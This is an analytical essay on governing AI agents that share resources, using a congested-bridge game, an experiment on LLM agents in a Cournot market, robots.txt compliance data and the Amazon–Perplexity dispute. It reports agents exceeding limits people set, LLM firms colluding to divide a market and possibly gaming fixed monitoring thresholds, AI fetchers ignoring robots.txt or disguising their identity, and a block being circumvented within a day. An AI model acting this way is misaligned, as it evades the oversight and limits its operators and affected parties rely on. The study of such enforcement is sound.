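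None of these studies measures both the collective benefit of a restriction and its cost to the individual agent. Luo and colleagues tested one agent at a time and measured security, not how much a restriction relieves a shared server. In tests where an attacker had planted instructions in the material an agent read, the agent carried out a high-risk action in 58.2% of cases with full access and 6.1% under PRISM. To measure both the collective benefit and the individual cost, a researcher could give a group of agents varied tasks on shared servers, remove one tool from every agent, and record which tasks each agent still finished and how long they took.

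## Why agents and operators break restrictions, and what makes them hold

All 18 agents in the road game do better when nobody crosses the bridge than when everybody does, but each agent does better still if it alone crosses. Game theorists say an agent defects when it breaks a restriction for private gain while others keep to it.

A locked gate on the bridge is a hard restriction because it makes defection impossible. Many limits are instead sanctioned rules, which an agent can break at the risk of a penalty, and providers often have no way to impose a hard restriction. In the two-server version of the game, a provider can remove the shared connector from its list, but an operator whose agent writes code can build another one, and each server then receives requests that look like everyone else's. A restriction can also fail when no operator decides to break it. In 2026, several AI developers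 disclosed incidents in which their agents exceeded limits that people had set.

### How much a violator gains

Suppose a rule bans crossing the bridge but nobody enforces it. The first agent to cross cuts its cost by 110, from 300 to 190. If *k* agents cross and the rest split evenly between the ordinary routes, each violator has a cost of 180 + 10*k* and each agent that obeys has a cost of 300 + 5*k*, the same as under a quota of *k* places. One more agent would save 110 − 5*k* by crossing too.

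| Violators (of 18) | Cost to each violator | Cost to each agent that obeys | Saving for the next violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 300 | 110 |
| 4 | 220 | 320 | 90 |
| 8 | 260 | 340 | 70 |
| 12 | 300 | 360 | 50 |
| 16 | 340 | 380 | 30 |
| 18 | 360 | – | – |

With fewer than 12 violators, each violator's trip is shorter than the 300 it would take if everyone obeyed. With 12, violators' trips take 300, and the trips of agents that obey take 360, the same as everyone's would with no ban. With more than 12, agents that obey have longer trips than they would with no ban. The time an agent saves by breaking the ban shrinks as more agents break it but never falls below 30, so among agents that only want a fast trip, an unenforced ban collapses completely.

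To deter the first violator, the expected penalty must be at least 110 minutes. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that the provider catches the violation. A provider that catches every violation can set the penalty at 110 minutes, but one that catches a tenth of them needs a penalty of 1,100 minutes, and one that catches a hundredth needs 11,000 minutes, the equivalent of more than 36 trips.

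Providers can also suspend violators. In the two-server version, an agent that neither server accepts must do both stages on its own machine, which takes 420 seconds instead of 300. It loses 120 seconds per job, slightly more than the 110 it gained by breaking the rule. A suspension of one job is therefore enough to deter violations if the providers catch every one, but it has to last ten jobs if they catch only one in ten.

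A weaker penalty can still do some good, because an expected penalty works like a fee. If the expected penalty is equivalent to 65 minutes, 10 agents cross instead of 18.

The temptation also depends on how many agents belong to the same operator, because a violator slows its operator's other agents too. Suppose an operator runs *m* of the 18 agents, spreads those that obey evenly over the ordinary routes, and expects every other operator to obey. If it sends *k* of its agents across, their total cost is

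*k*(180 + 10*k*) + (*m* − *k*)(300 + 5*k*)

which is lowest when *k* is about 12 − *m*/2. An operator with eight agents or fewer would send all of them across, one with 12 would send six, and one that ran all 18 would send only three. A ban is therefore harder to sustain among many small operators than among a few large ones.

### Laws that hold without penalties

Catching violators takes effort, so a designer would prefer a rule that agents have their own reasons to follow. Useful social laws leave every agent able to reach its goals, but they don't ensure that agents have a reason to obey, because their designers assume obedience. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) dropped that assumption because agents built by different designers may not obey a law that works against them.

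His agents reason from the worst case. They judge each action by the lowest payoff it could bring, given what the other agent might do. This suits an agent whose operator has signed a contract to deliver certain tasks and must not fall short. In a game between two such agents, a law is stable if three things are true whenever the other agent obeys:

- Each agent has an allowed action that guarantees at least the payoff the designer has promised.
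- No forbidden action guarantees more than the allowed ones do.
- All the allowed actions guarantee the same payoff.

In a simplified version of Tennenholtz's main example, two agents each choose one of four investments. The table shows one agent's payoff when the other chooses A or B.

| Own choice | If the other chooses A | If the other chooses B | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
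| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the law requires both agents to choose A, either can switch to D and be sure of a payoff of 3. If it requires one to choose A and the other B, they can exploit each other in the same way. But a law that only forbids C and D is stable, because an agent that breaks it doesn't know whether the other will choose A or B, and so might get 3 or nothing. Leaving agents some freedom can therefore make a law harder to exploit.

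This protection works only on cautious agents. If the other agent picks A or B by coin toss, breaking the law yields 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for obeying. An operator that runs thousands of jobs and cares about the average would break the law.

Some games have no stable law. Suppose one agent inspects one of two servers, and another wants to use whichever server the first is not inspecting. Whatever pair of choices the law prescribes, one agent gains by switching. Allowing an agent to choose either server doesn't help if all the payoffs differ, because one server then guarantees a higher payoff than the other.

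The only stable law in the road game is a useless one that orders all 18 agents to cross the bridge, which guarantees each of them a cost of 360. If crossing is banned and the other 17 agents obey, an agent that crosses has a cost of exactly 190 however the others split, because each of them shares one of its two roads. An agent that obeys may have a cost as high as 390, so even the most cautious agent would cross. Any law that forbids even one agent to cross fails in the same way, because crossing always lowers an agent's cost by at least 30.

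Stable laws are better suited to miscoordination. Once a gate has closed the bridge, a law that assigns nine agents to each route is stable, because an agent that switches raises its own loss from 300 to 310. A penalty can make a ban on the bridge stable too, and a smaller penalty is enough for cautious agents, because an agent that considers only the worst case treats any chance of detection as a certainty. With assigned routes, a penalty of 110 would stop such an agent from crossing even if the provider caught only one violation in a hundred. Deterring an agent that weighs average outcomes would take a penalty of 11,000.

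Finding a stable law can be hard even for a designer who knows every payoff. Tennenholtz proved that the problem is NP-complete, using the kind of logic puzzle that Shoham and Tennenholtz used, in which every line must contain at least one correct statement. For each line, an agent has one raid and seven peaceful actions, one for each way of making the line true. The raid is profitable against the peaceful actions of every other line but loses against those of its own. A law must allow at least one peaceful action for each line, or an agent could safely break it with that line's raid. But agents are hurt when their peaceful actions assume opposite truth values, so the allowed actions must all agree, and together they give a solution to the puzzle.

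The problem is much easier if one agent has few options. A computer can then try every subset of those options and work out what the other agent should be allowed to do in each case.

### A ban in the prompt and a ban with fines

Most operators give a language-model agent its rules in the prompt. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a ban written in the prompt with one backed by penalties. They used a version of the Cournot game in which two firms choose how much to make of each of two products. Lin and colleagues (2024) had reported that language models playing this game tend to divide the market, with each firm taking one product.

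The figures from that earlier study show why. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output, and each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. At equilibrium both firms make both products, and each earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only the product that is cheaper for it to produce, each earns 1,800.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the others. These six configurations played 90 runs under each of three conditions:

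- **No rule.** The agents were told only to maximise profit.
- **A written ban.** The prompt prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production. It warned that the agents' decisions might be monitored, but no penalty followed a violation.
- **Monitoring and sanctions.** A program checked the public market data for signs of collusion, such as each firm specialising in one product. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and as a last resort suspended it from the market. Firms could regain good standing by competing again.

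The researchers scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), according to how much more specialised and concentrated the market was than at equilibrium.

| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban made no reliable difference. Severe cases fell from 45 to 40, which could easily be chance. Grok-4 Fast colluded less under the ban (its average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40), while GPT-5 Mini colluded more (its average rose from 2.93 to 3.60). Sanctions lowered the average score in all six configurations.

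The threat of sanctions was not enough by itself. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, starting in about the fifth round on average, and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The agents seem to have changed course after warnings and fines more often than they avoided sanctions from the start.

The effect of the fines is also hard to separate from the effect of the messages that came with them. In each round, the prompt included a firm's current status, the penalties it had paid and instructions for recovering, such as advice to diversify across products. Agents under the written ban received no such updates, and no condition provided the updates without any fines. The program also penalised the same patterns the researchers used to score collusion, so firms could have learned to avoid those patterns without competing harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that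 fixed thresholds invite this kind of gaming.

Their condition for deterrence, which also gave the figure of 110 for the bridge, is that the probability of enforcement multiplied by the loss it causes must at least equal the gain from breaking the rule. On the figures from Lin and colleagues, each firm gains about 356 per round by dividing the market. The lowest fine would take 630 from a profit of 1,800, so the program would have to impose it in at least 57% of rounds to remove the gain. With the highest fine, 20% of rounds would be enough.

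### From cartels to the bridge

Sanctions could work more easily in this market than they would on the bridge. A cartel is unstable in any single round, because if one firm keeps to its own product, its rival can earn an extra 200 by also making 20 units of that product. Sanctions therefore only have to disrupt the cartel, and each firm's self-interest then helps to stop it re-forming. On the bridge, agents always gain by crossing, so sanctions would have to deter them on every trip. The fall from 50% to 5.6% may therefore overstate how well the same fines would work against a Braess-like loss.

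The ban on the bridge is easier to enforce in other respects. A provider that sees every call to a tool can recognise a forbidden call at once, whereas the monitoring program had to infer collusion from patterns over several rounds. Cartel members have no reason to report each other because they all profit from the collusion, but each agent that crosses the bridge slows others down, which gives the agents that obey a reason to report it. Operators might agree to the fines in advance, since each does better under an enforced ban than with the bridge open to all.

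The failure of the written ban probably carries over more directly. An agent told to finish quickly has a strong reason to cross, and a sentence in its prompt doesn't change what it gains by crossing. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested similarly kept overloading a shared server, even when their prompt put staying within capacity first. Nobody appears to have tested the same three conditions on the bridge itself.

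### Two voluntary rules on the internet

The internet has relied for decades on rules that nobody enforces, with mixed results. One rule that has mostly held comes from the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which computers use to send each other data. The rule requires a sender to slow down when a full link drops some of its data packets. According to *On incremental deployability* (2018), if all senders do this, they divide the capacity in a way that nearly maximises their total benefit. But a sender that doesn't slow down can take capacity from those that do.

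*Near Rationality and Competitive Equilibria in Networked Systems*, from 2004, cites a game-theoretic analysis of TCP SACK, a common variant of TCP, in which every sender at equilibrium would switch congestion control off and the network would probably collapse. No such collapse had happened, although more and more computers were using TCP SACK. The paper suggests that senders may settle for a near-equilibrium, in which none of them could gain more than a small amount by cheating. In its model, the standard settings are close to such a point when a network has many senders.

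Habit may also matter. TCP comes with the operating system, and few people would know how to change it. Developers of agent toolkits could likewise make good behaviour the default, but an agent that writes its own code can easily override it. The gain from using the bridge is also large, since the first violator saves over a third of its travel time.

A voluntary rule can also weaken without anybody openly breaking it. Older TCP senders slow down when packets are lost, but the first version of BBR, Google's method for controlling how fast computers send data, does not treat loss as a signal to slow down. *Model-Based Insights on the Performance, Fairness, and Stability of BBR* (2022) finds that when *N* BBR senders share a link that can hold only a short queue, their total traffic settles at 5*N*/(4*N* + 1) times the link's capacity. Ten senders would exceed the capacity by 22% and lose about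 18% of what they sent, without slowing down. Any older TCP senders on the link would keep slowing down until they had almost no capacity left. An engineer who adopts such a method may only be trying to make a service faster.

The other rule is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated programs should not fetch. It is a request, and *terms.txt* (2026) calls it a "preference signal" that websites now use in place of a licensing system. TollBit (2025), a company that helps websites charge AI bots for access, reports that 3.3% of those bots' requests went against robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reports that the share reached 30% in the last quarter of 2025.

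TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and some of the increase may come from websites disallowing more pages. Its figure for the first half of 2026 uses a different measure. About 15% of the AI page-fetchers it identified on European sites reached pages that those sites had disallowed, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it. PPC Land (2026) points out that some other programs may look better only because few sites have named them.

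Many of these operators would deny that they are breaking a rule. The robots.txt standard covers crawlers, which collect pages on their own schedule, but does not specify what should happen when a person asks an assistant to read a page. OpenAI says the file may not apply to such requests, and in December 2025 it removed a statement that ChatGPT-User, its program for handling them, complies with the file. Perplexity and Google say their equivalent programs generally ignore the file, while Anthropic says all of its bots respect it. TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a violation, whatever the operator's policy.

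In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) sent such programs to two websites that the researchers controlled. Anthropic's program made 99.9% of its page requests within an hour after reading robots.txt. The researchers saw no request for the file from OpenAI's program, and none that they could attribute to xAI's. The sites allowed all visitors, so the test shows which programs looked up the rules but is only indirect evidence of which would have obeyed them.

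They also tested a signal closer to TCP's. An overloaded server can reply with a Retry-After message, which specifies how long the sender should wait before trying again. The researchers set the wait to ten seconds, and none of the three services waited and then retried. Anthropic's program stopped after one attempt. OpenAI's stopped after one kind of refusal but retried too early after another. xAI's sent several overlapping requests for each question, a median of six, whether or not the server was overloaded.

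The two rules differ in who benefits from them. Senders that follow TCP keep the network usable for themselves, so each has some stake in the rule. An AI company that obeys robots.txt mostly benefits the website, and its user goes without an answer that a rival's assistant might provide. A ban on the bridge is like TCP in that the agents themselves share the benefit, but it is like robots.txt in how much a single violator gains.

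Websites have begun to block AI agents instead of asking them to stay out. From 15 September 2026, Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, blocks AI agents by default on pages with advertising on domains new to its service. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes the same change. Agents can't ignore a block as they can a request in a file, but this one stops only the agents that Cloudflare recognises.

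### Why limits depend on identity

A program that requests a web page usually names itself in a line called the User-Agent, but it can write anything there. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs gave their own names. xAI's gave the name of an ordinary browser and sent requests from more than a thousand networks, so a website that wanted to limit xAI could not have identified it by name or address. *terms.txt* recounts that in August 2025 Cloudflare documented Perplexity using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler.

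An operator can get around a limit without disguising its agents by dividing the work among more of them. If a service gives each account a token bucket that refills at 60 requests per minute, an operator with ten accounts can send 600 requests per minute while every account stays within its limit.

Splitting also defeats lotteries. If 18 agents enter a draw for two permits to cross the bridge, each has a one-in-nine chance. An operator that enters one agent under ten names raises its chance of getting at least one permit to 61%, if no one else does the same. If all 18 operators do it, each operator's chance returns to about one in nine, and the provider has 180 entries to process.

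A cap on total use is more robust, because false names can affect only who gets the places.

Penalties are especially easy to evade because an operator can abandon a suspended account and open another. If opening an account takes the equivalent of five minutes, an operator that gains 110 minutes from each violation loses only five to a permanent ban. A suspension can deter violations only if it applies to the operator behind the account or if new accounts are expensive. A provider could, for example, require a deposit for each account and keep it after a violation. If the provider caught one violation in ten, the deposit would have to be worth at least 1,100 minutes.

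Detection also depends on identity. An operator that builds its own connector uses one server for retrieval and another for analysis, so each provider sees only an ordinary request. The two providers could find the violation by comparing their records, but only if the agent used the same identity on both servers.

Engineers are working on identities that are harder to fake. Under Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth and related proposals for internet standards, an agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key so a website can check who sent them. Chen and colleagues argue that any way of enforcing a website's rules needs something like this first. But a signature proves only that the sender holds a certain key. An operator can create as many keys as it likes, so somebody still has to tie each key to a person or company.

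When an agent runs on another company's software, a website may see only the company that passes the request along, not the agent's operator. Cloudflare has proposed that these intermediaries add a line to each request naming the operator and how it will use the content. That line could be false. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare says that bots which abuse its signals lose their verified status, and with it access to many of the sites on its network.

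## Who can set restrictions, and in whose interest

Closing the bridge saves every agent 60 minutes, but only if somebody can close it to all 18 agents and has a reason to. An operator controls only its own agents, and a provider only its own service. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much common control the agents are under.

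### Three tiers of control

In the first tier, singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. A company that ran all 18 agents could ban the bridge, or let only a few cross, without asking anyone else. The Gradient Institute gives the example of a team of agents sharing a pool of online service credits that refills once a day. Each agent uses credits freely on its own task, the pool runs out early, and every task stalls, even those that used few credits. A company can fix this by giving each agent an allowance.

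The Gradient Institute discusses this example under its second tier because it treats a division or team with its own authority as an organisation too. A company whose teams each deploy their own agents may therefore have less control over those agents than it expects.

The second tier is federated governance, in which several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. The participants may write the rules together, or one party, such as the owner of a marketplace, may set them for everyone. Suppose several companies' agents draw on the same reservoir or power line. Each takes what its task requires, and together they take more than the resource can sustain. A company that tells its agents to hold back loses out to those that don't, so the Gradient Institute lists no remedy that one company can apply alone. The participants can agree on usage limits and test their agents together in a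 simulation. Whoever runs the shared system can set prices or quotas, and can slow or pause everyone's agents when total use gets too high.

The Gradient Institute wants the trigger for such a pause kept secret so that agents can't game it. In their market experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead used a public file that listed every penalty and every way back to good standing, and a permanent log that recorded how the program applied them. Secrecy might prevent a rush like the one that may have set off China's trading halts. But operators can't check whether a secret limit also applies to the platform's own agents. One compromise would be to publish the rule and show the exact threshold only to an outside auditor.

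In the third tier, open environments, no authority covers all the agents. A company can restrict its own agents to narrow tasks, cap their requests and spending, and treat every unknown agent as possibly hostile. It can also adopt voluntary standards, but it can't make others adopt them. If a failure spreads across several platforms, no single operator can stop it. According to the Gradient Institute, no standards body has brought operators together to plan for this, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted a shared service.

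The Gradient Institute says that a company chooses its tier by deciding where to deploy. It warns that a customer can connect an agent to a service built for people, which may change the company's tier without the company choosing to.

### Model developers and operators

A model developer can train its model to avoid an action, or refuse requests sent to its servers. It also sees traffic from many operators at once. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on three families of models, so three developers acting together could restrict most of these agents. A developer that lets people download its model loses most of this control.

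Developers with a large share of the agents have some reason to restrict them. Suppose all 18 agents cross the bridge and one developer's model runs 12 of them. If the developer keeps eight of its agents off the bridge and divides them evenly between the ordinary routes, those eight take 350 minutes each and its other four take 280. Its users' average travel time falls from 360 minutes to about 327. A developer with only six agents could lower its users' average to about 353 at best, because most of the congestion they face comes from other developers' agents.

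The developer with 12 agents would still have trouble keeping its customers. The six agents that run on a rival's model would also finish in 280 minutes, without the rival sacrificing anything. Any of the eight users whose agents stayed off the bridge could cut their trip from 350 minutes to 290 by switching to a model that crosses. Those users might also object that their agents were serving the developer's other customers at their expense.

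An operator has more detailed control because it chooses its agents' tools, writes their instructions, sets their budgets and can read their logs. But it usually can't see other operators' agents, and most operators run too small a share of the agents on a service to gain from restricting only their own. They might gain from a rule that also binds everyone else, but a platform or a government would have to enforce it.

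### Platforms that sell access

A platform, such as a cloud service or an online marketplace, can refuse requests, charge for them or withdraw a tool. It sees every request to its own service but little of what an agent does elsewhere. Payment networks see purchases at many businesses. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase. A network with this information could in principle limit agents' purchases across many shops.

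Platforms gain when their services stay fast, but they may also gain from congestion. In the two-server version of the road game, each server handles nine jobs before the connector appears and 18 afterwards. A provider that charges per job therefore doubles its sales while every user waits 60 seconds longer. Limiting each server to ten jobs would minimize total waiting time, but each provider would have to turn away eight paying customers. A provider has a reason to do this only if users would pay more for faster service or would otherwise leave.

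A platform that runs its own agents also has a motive to exempt them from its restrictions. Suppose the owner of the bridge lets its own six agents cross and bans everyone else's. Its agents then take 240 minutes and the other 12 take 330, whereas all 18 would take 300 under a uniform ban. The owner could truthfully say that its rule makes everyone better off than having no restriction, when they all took 360 minutes. But the 12 outsiders would each take 30 minutes longer than under a uniform ban because of an exemption that benefits only the owner.

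Platforms may also learn to profit from the agents that visit them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work by Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers harm consumers by separately learning to exploit the biases of shopping agents, without any agreement between them.

### Amazon and Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows how hard it can be to judge why a platform restricts agents. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon accounts. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that ban on 4 August.

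Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains the judges' reasoning. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the user's own machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the page but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the user, with the assistant's help, is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

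Amazon complains that Perplexity did not disclose when its agent was shopping for a person and that it sent sensitive data to its own servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Disclosure matters for any limit on agents, because a shop can't apply the limit if agents pass as human customers. Amazon also argued that an agent does far more than a browser that displays pages. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" when it asked the full court to reconsider.

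Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of a law against breaking and entering. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, agrees that the user operates the assistant. The judges added that a ban would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Perplexity has also said Amazon's real concern is that agents don't look at advertisements.

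On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The judges had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims, and they sent the case back to the lower court. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the decision potentially gives AI developers some protection. An agent that connects to Amazon from its developer's servers might not have the same protection, because the court's reasoning depended on Comet running on the user's machine.

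Amazon can still set terms of service. But those terms bind the shopper who accepted them, so enforcing them could mean suspending Amazon's own customers. Amazon can also try to block the assistant technically. It said in its complaint that it did this in August 2025 and that Perplexity got around the block within a day.

The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers, so the judges did not have to decide whether agents were overloading those computers. If a platform says a restriction protects its servers, it is useful to check whether the restriction also covers the platform's own agents. Amazon has its own shopping agents, including Buy for Me, which places orders on other retailers' websites. A cap on requests per customer, whatever software the customer uses, would protect the servers without singling out a competitor.

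Rival developers may have another argument under European law. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered Google's refusal to let an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers work with Android Auto, its software for car displays. The court held that such a refusal by a dominant company can be illegal even if the app would be viable without access. The company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. US courts give companies more freedom to choose whom they deal with.

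### Protocol and standards bodies

Standards bodies write the rules that let agents and tools work together, but they can't force anyone to follow those rules and don't see the agents' traffic. Their members gain when many companies adopt a standard, and companies are less likely to adopt one that slows their agents down.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, created the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and MCP is now one of the new foundation's projects. The new foundation's governing board decides on budgets and new projects, while MCP's maintainers control the protocol. MCP has no standard field for limits on total use. The maintainers would have to approve one, and many of them work for companies that sell agents or tools. Even if they approved it, each provider would decide whether to use it.

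In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It has three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). NIST is still working on identity, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on the subject, appeared in October. Reliable identities would make quotas and penalties harder to evade, but none of the three lines of work is specifically about the load that many agents place on a shared service.

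One of the initiative's goals could even add to that load. NIST says in its launch statement that it wants agents to work smoothly with one another and with outside systems, which is what the connector in the two-server game does. A standards body could reduce the risk by testing a new connection with as many agents as it expects will use the connection.

Many other groups are writing standards for agents. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, examined two of the main bodies behind the web and the internet and found less direct duplication than one might expect. The Gradient Institute is more concerned about work that nobody has taken on. For example, technical standards for agent identities exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues the identities. The institute compares this with website encryption, which spread after the non-profit Let's Encrypt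 began issuing free certificates automatically.

### What governments have done so far

A government can ban an action, tax it or require companies to report it, and its rules bind every company within its territory. It also has reason to consider people who don't use agents. But it seldom knows how busy a server is or what an action is worth to an agent, and it may rely on the companies it regulates for that information. Governments also have trouble identifying agents. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government does not yet have a unified system for identifying AI agents across its own agencies.

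The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in September 2026 mostly concern each company's own conduct, judging by the steps announced since. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps do not require the companies to test how their agents affect one another or limit the agents' combined use of a service, so an auditor could find every company's controls satisfactory even if their agents were slowing each other down.

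Liability law has a similar gap. A court usually looks for someone whose conduct caused the harm, but when 18 agents cross the bridge, each adds a little to the others' delay and none makes the decisive contribution. The Gradient Institute points out that the injured party may then have nobody to sue. It leaves open whether existing law could be extended to cover such cases.

### When the agents gain and the buyers lose

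A government may also have to stop a restriction that benefits every agent. In the Cournot game, capping each of the two firms at 27 units raises their joint profit by 324. Economists measure buyers' benefit by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay.

When the price is 120 minus total output *Q*, consumer surplus is *Q*²/2. The cap cuts the firms' sales from 72 units to 54, which lowers consumer surplus from 2,592 to 1,458, a loss of 1,134. Most of this loss, 972, comes from buyers paying 18 more for each of the 54 units still sold. The other 162 is the surplus buyers would have gained from the 18 units the firms no longer make. The buyers lose three and a half times as much as the firms gain.

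A uniform restriction can also benefit buyers. If a regulator sets a minimum output for each firm above the 36 units they would choose freely, both will make exactly that minimum.

| Rule for each firm | Price | Firms' joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 27 units | 66 | 2,916 | 1,458 | 4,374 |
| No rule | 48 | 2,592 | 2,592 | 5,184 |
| At least 45 units | 30 | 1,620 | 4,050 | 5,670 |
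| At least 54 units | 12 | 0 | 5,832 | 5,832 |

The cap is the best of these rules for the firms but the worst for everyone together. Real firms might leave the market rather than accept a minimum that leaves them with no profit, so the last row is a limit, not a proposal. But a search algorithm such as SOAR will find a cartel if it is set to maximise the firms' profits, so a designer has to decide whose payoffs count before looking for the best restriction.

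### What competition law says about agreed limits

If the two firms agreed on the cap themselves, they would almost certainly break the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its claimed benefits. EU law has a similar ban. It allows exceptions if, among other conditions, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, but this cap would only harm consumers.

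A European case from 2008 closely resembles the cap. Ireland's main beef processors planned to cut the industry's capacity by about 25%, the same proportion by which the cap cuts output. Processors that stayed in business would pay those that left. The processors argued that the industry had too much capacity, but the Court of Justice held that the plan's object was to restrict competition.

A limit that competitors can't legally agree on can be legal when a government imposes it. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the US Supreme Court allowed a California programme that restricted the sale of raisins to keep prices up, because the Sherman Act did not apply to the state's own action. Competition law therefore doesn't always protect buyers, since farmers or AI companies that can't legally agree on a cap may still lobby the government for one.

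A ban on the bridge differs from a cartel because the travellers save time and nobody has to pay more. Courts accept that competitors sometimes need common rules. In a 1984 case about American college football, the Supreme Court recognised that teams can't hold a competition without agreeing on how to play. It therefore weighed the benefits of the limits on televised games instead of condemning them automatically. It still struck them down because they reduced output and raised prices. Operators that agreed on how many requests each may send would probably face a similar inquiry. Their case would be stronger if the limit applied only to a congested server and left them free to compete on everything else.

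Researchers also struggle to tell useful cooperation from collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that a 2026 review of measures against collusion, by Idowu and colleagues, lists this "boundary problem" as an open challenge. A program that monitored agents only for coordinated behaviour could flag both the bridge ban and the cartel. To tell them apart, it would also need data on prices and on what happens to people outside the agreement.

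Competition law is also hard to apply to firms that reach a cartel's outcome without an agreement. The Gradient Institute cites research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after stations adopted pricing software. The programs could not communicate directly. If two agents separately learn to make 27 units each, buyers lose just as much as under an agreed cap, but a prosecutor may find no agreement to challenge. A marketplace could look for the pattern in its sales data, but it may have little reason to if it earns a percentage of each sale.

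### One central rule-maker or many

The case for central rules is strongest when an agent can easily replace one harmful option with another. If two companies each own one of two identical bridges, neither can reduce congestion by closing its own, and a company that charges for crossing would lose its toll revenue to its rival if it did. Both bridges have to close together, which requires an agreement between the companies or an authority over both.

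In an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Vincent Boulanin and colleagues argue for international coordination because they think "fragmentary governance efforts can only be ineffective". They say that nothing requires or enables AI laboratories to test how their agents interact. They propose neutral environments where models from different companies can be tested together, and shared norms for how agents behave towards each other. They are mainly concerned with dangers such as escalating cyberattacks, where one careless participant can harm everyone. A slow server does less damage, so it is a weaker reason for international rules.

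The argument for having many rule-makers is largely that they already have the information they need to set limits. In the two-server game, each provider can set the right quota using what it knows about its own server and users, without consulting the other. A central authority would have to collect this information and keep it up to date. If it set one quota for every service and got it wrong, every service would suffer, whereas separate providers can try different limits and copy those that work. Users can also leave a provider whose rules mainly serve itself, as long as another provider is available.

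The Gradient Institute expects open environments to depend on polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in the same area. The political economist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that had managed shared resources in this way for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the common pasture than they could feed over the winter. The villagers didn't need to calculate the best number of cows, and they could easily check whether a neighbour was cheating.

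Agents on the open internet lack many of the conditions that helped Törbel. The villagers knew each other and expected to remain neighbours. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents each. New options also appear quickly. The Gradient Institute cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If a registry removes a harmful server, an agent may soon write a copy.

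Central and local rules can also work together. The Gradient Institute points to aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems under a common international framework. For AI agents, a common framework could cover identity and the reporting of total load, while each provider sets the limit for its own servers. The two bridge owners would still have no reason to close their bridges under this arrangement. An authority over both companies would have to close the bridges or charge for crossing them, and it would need figures from both to know whether that helped.
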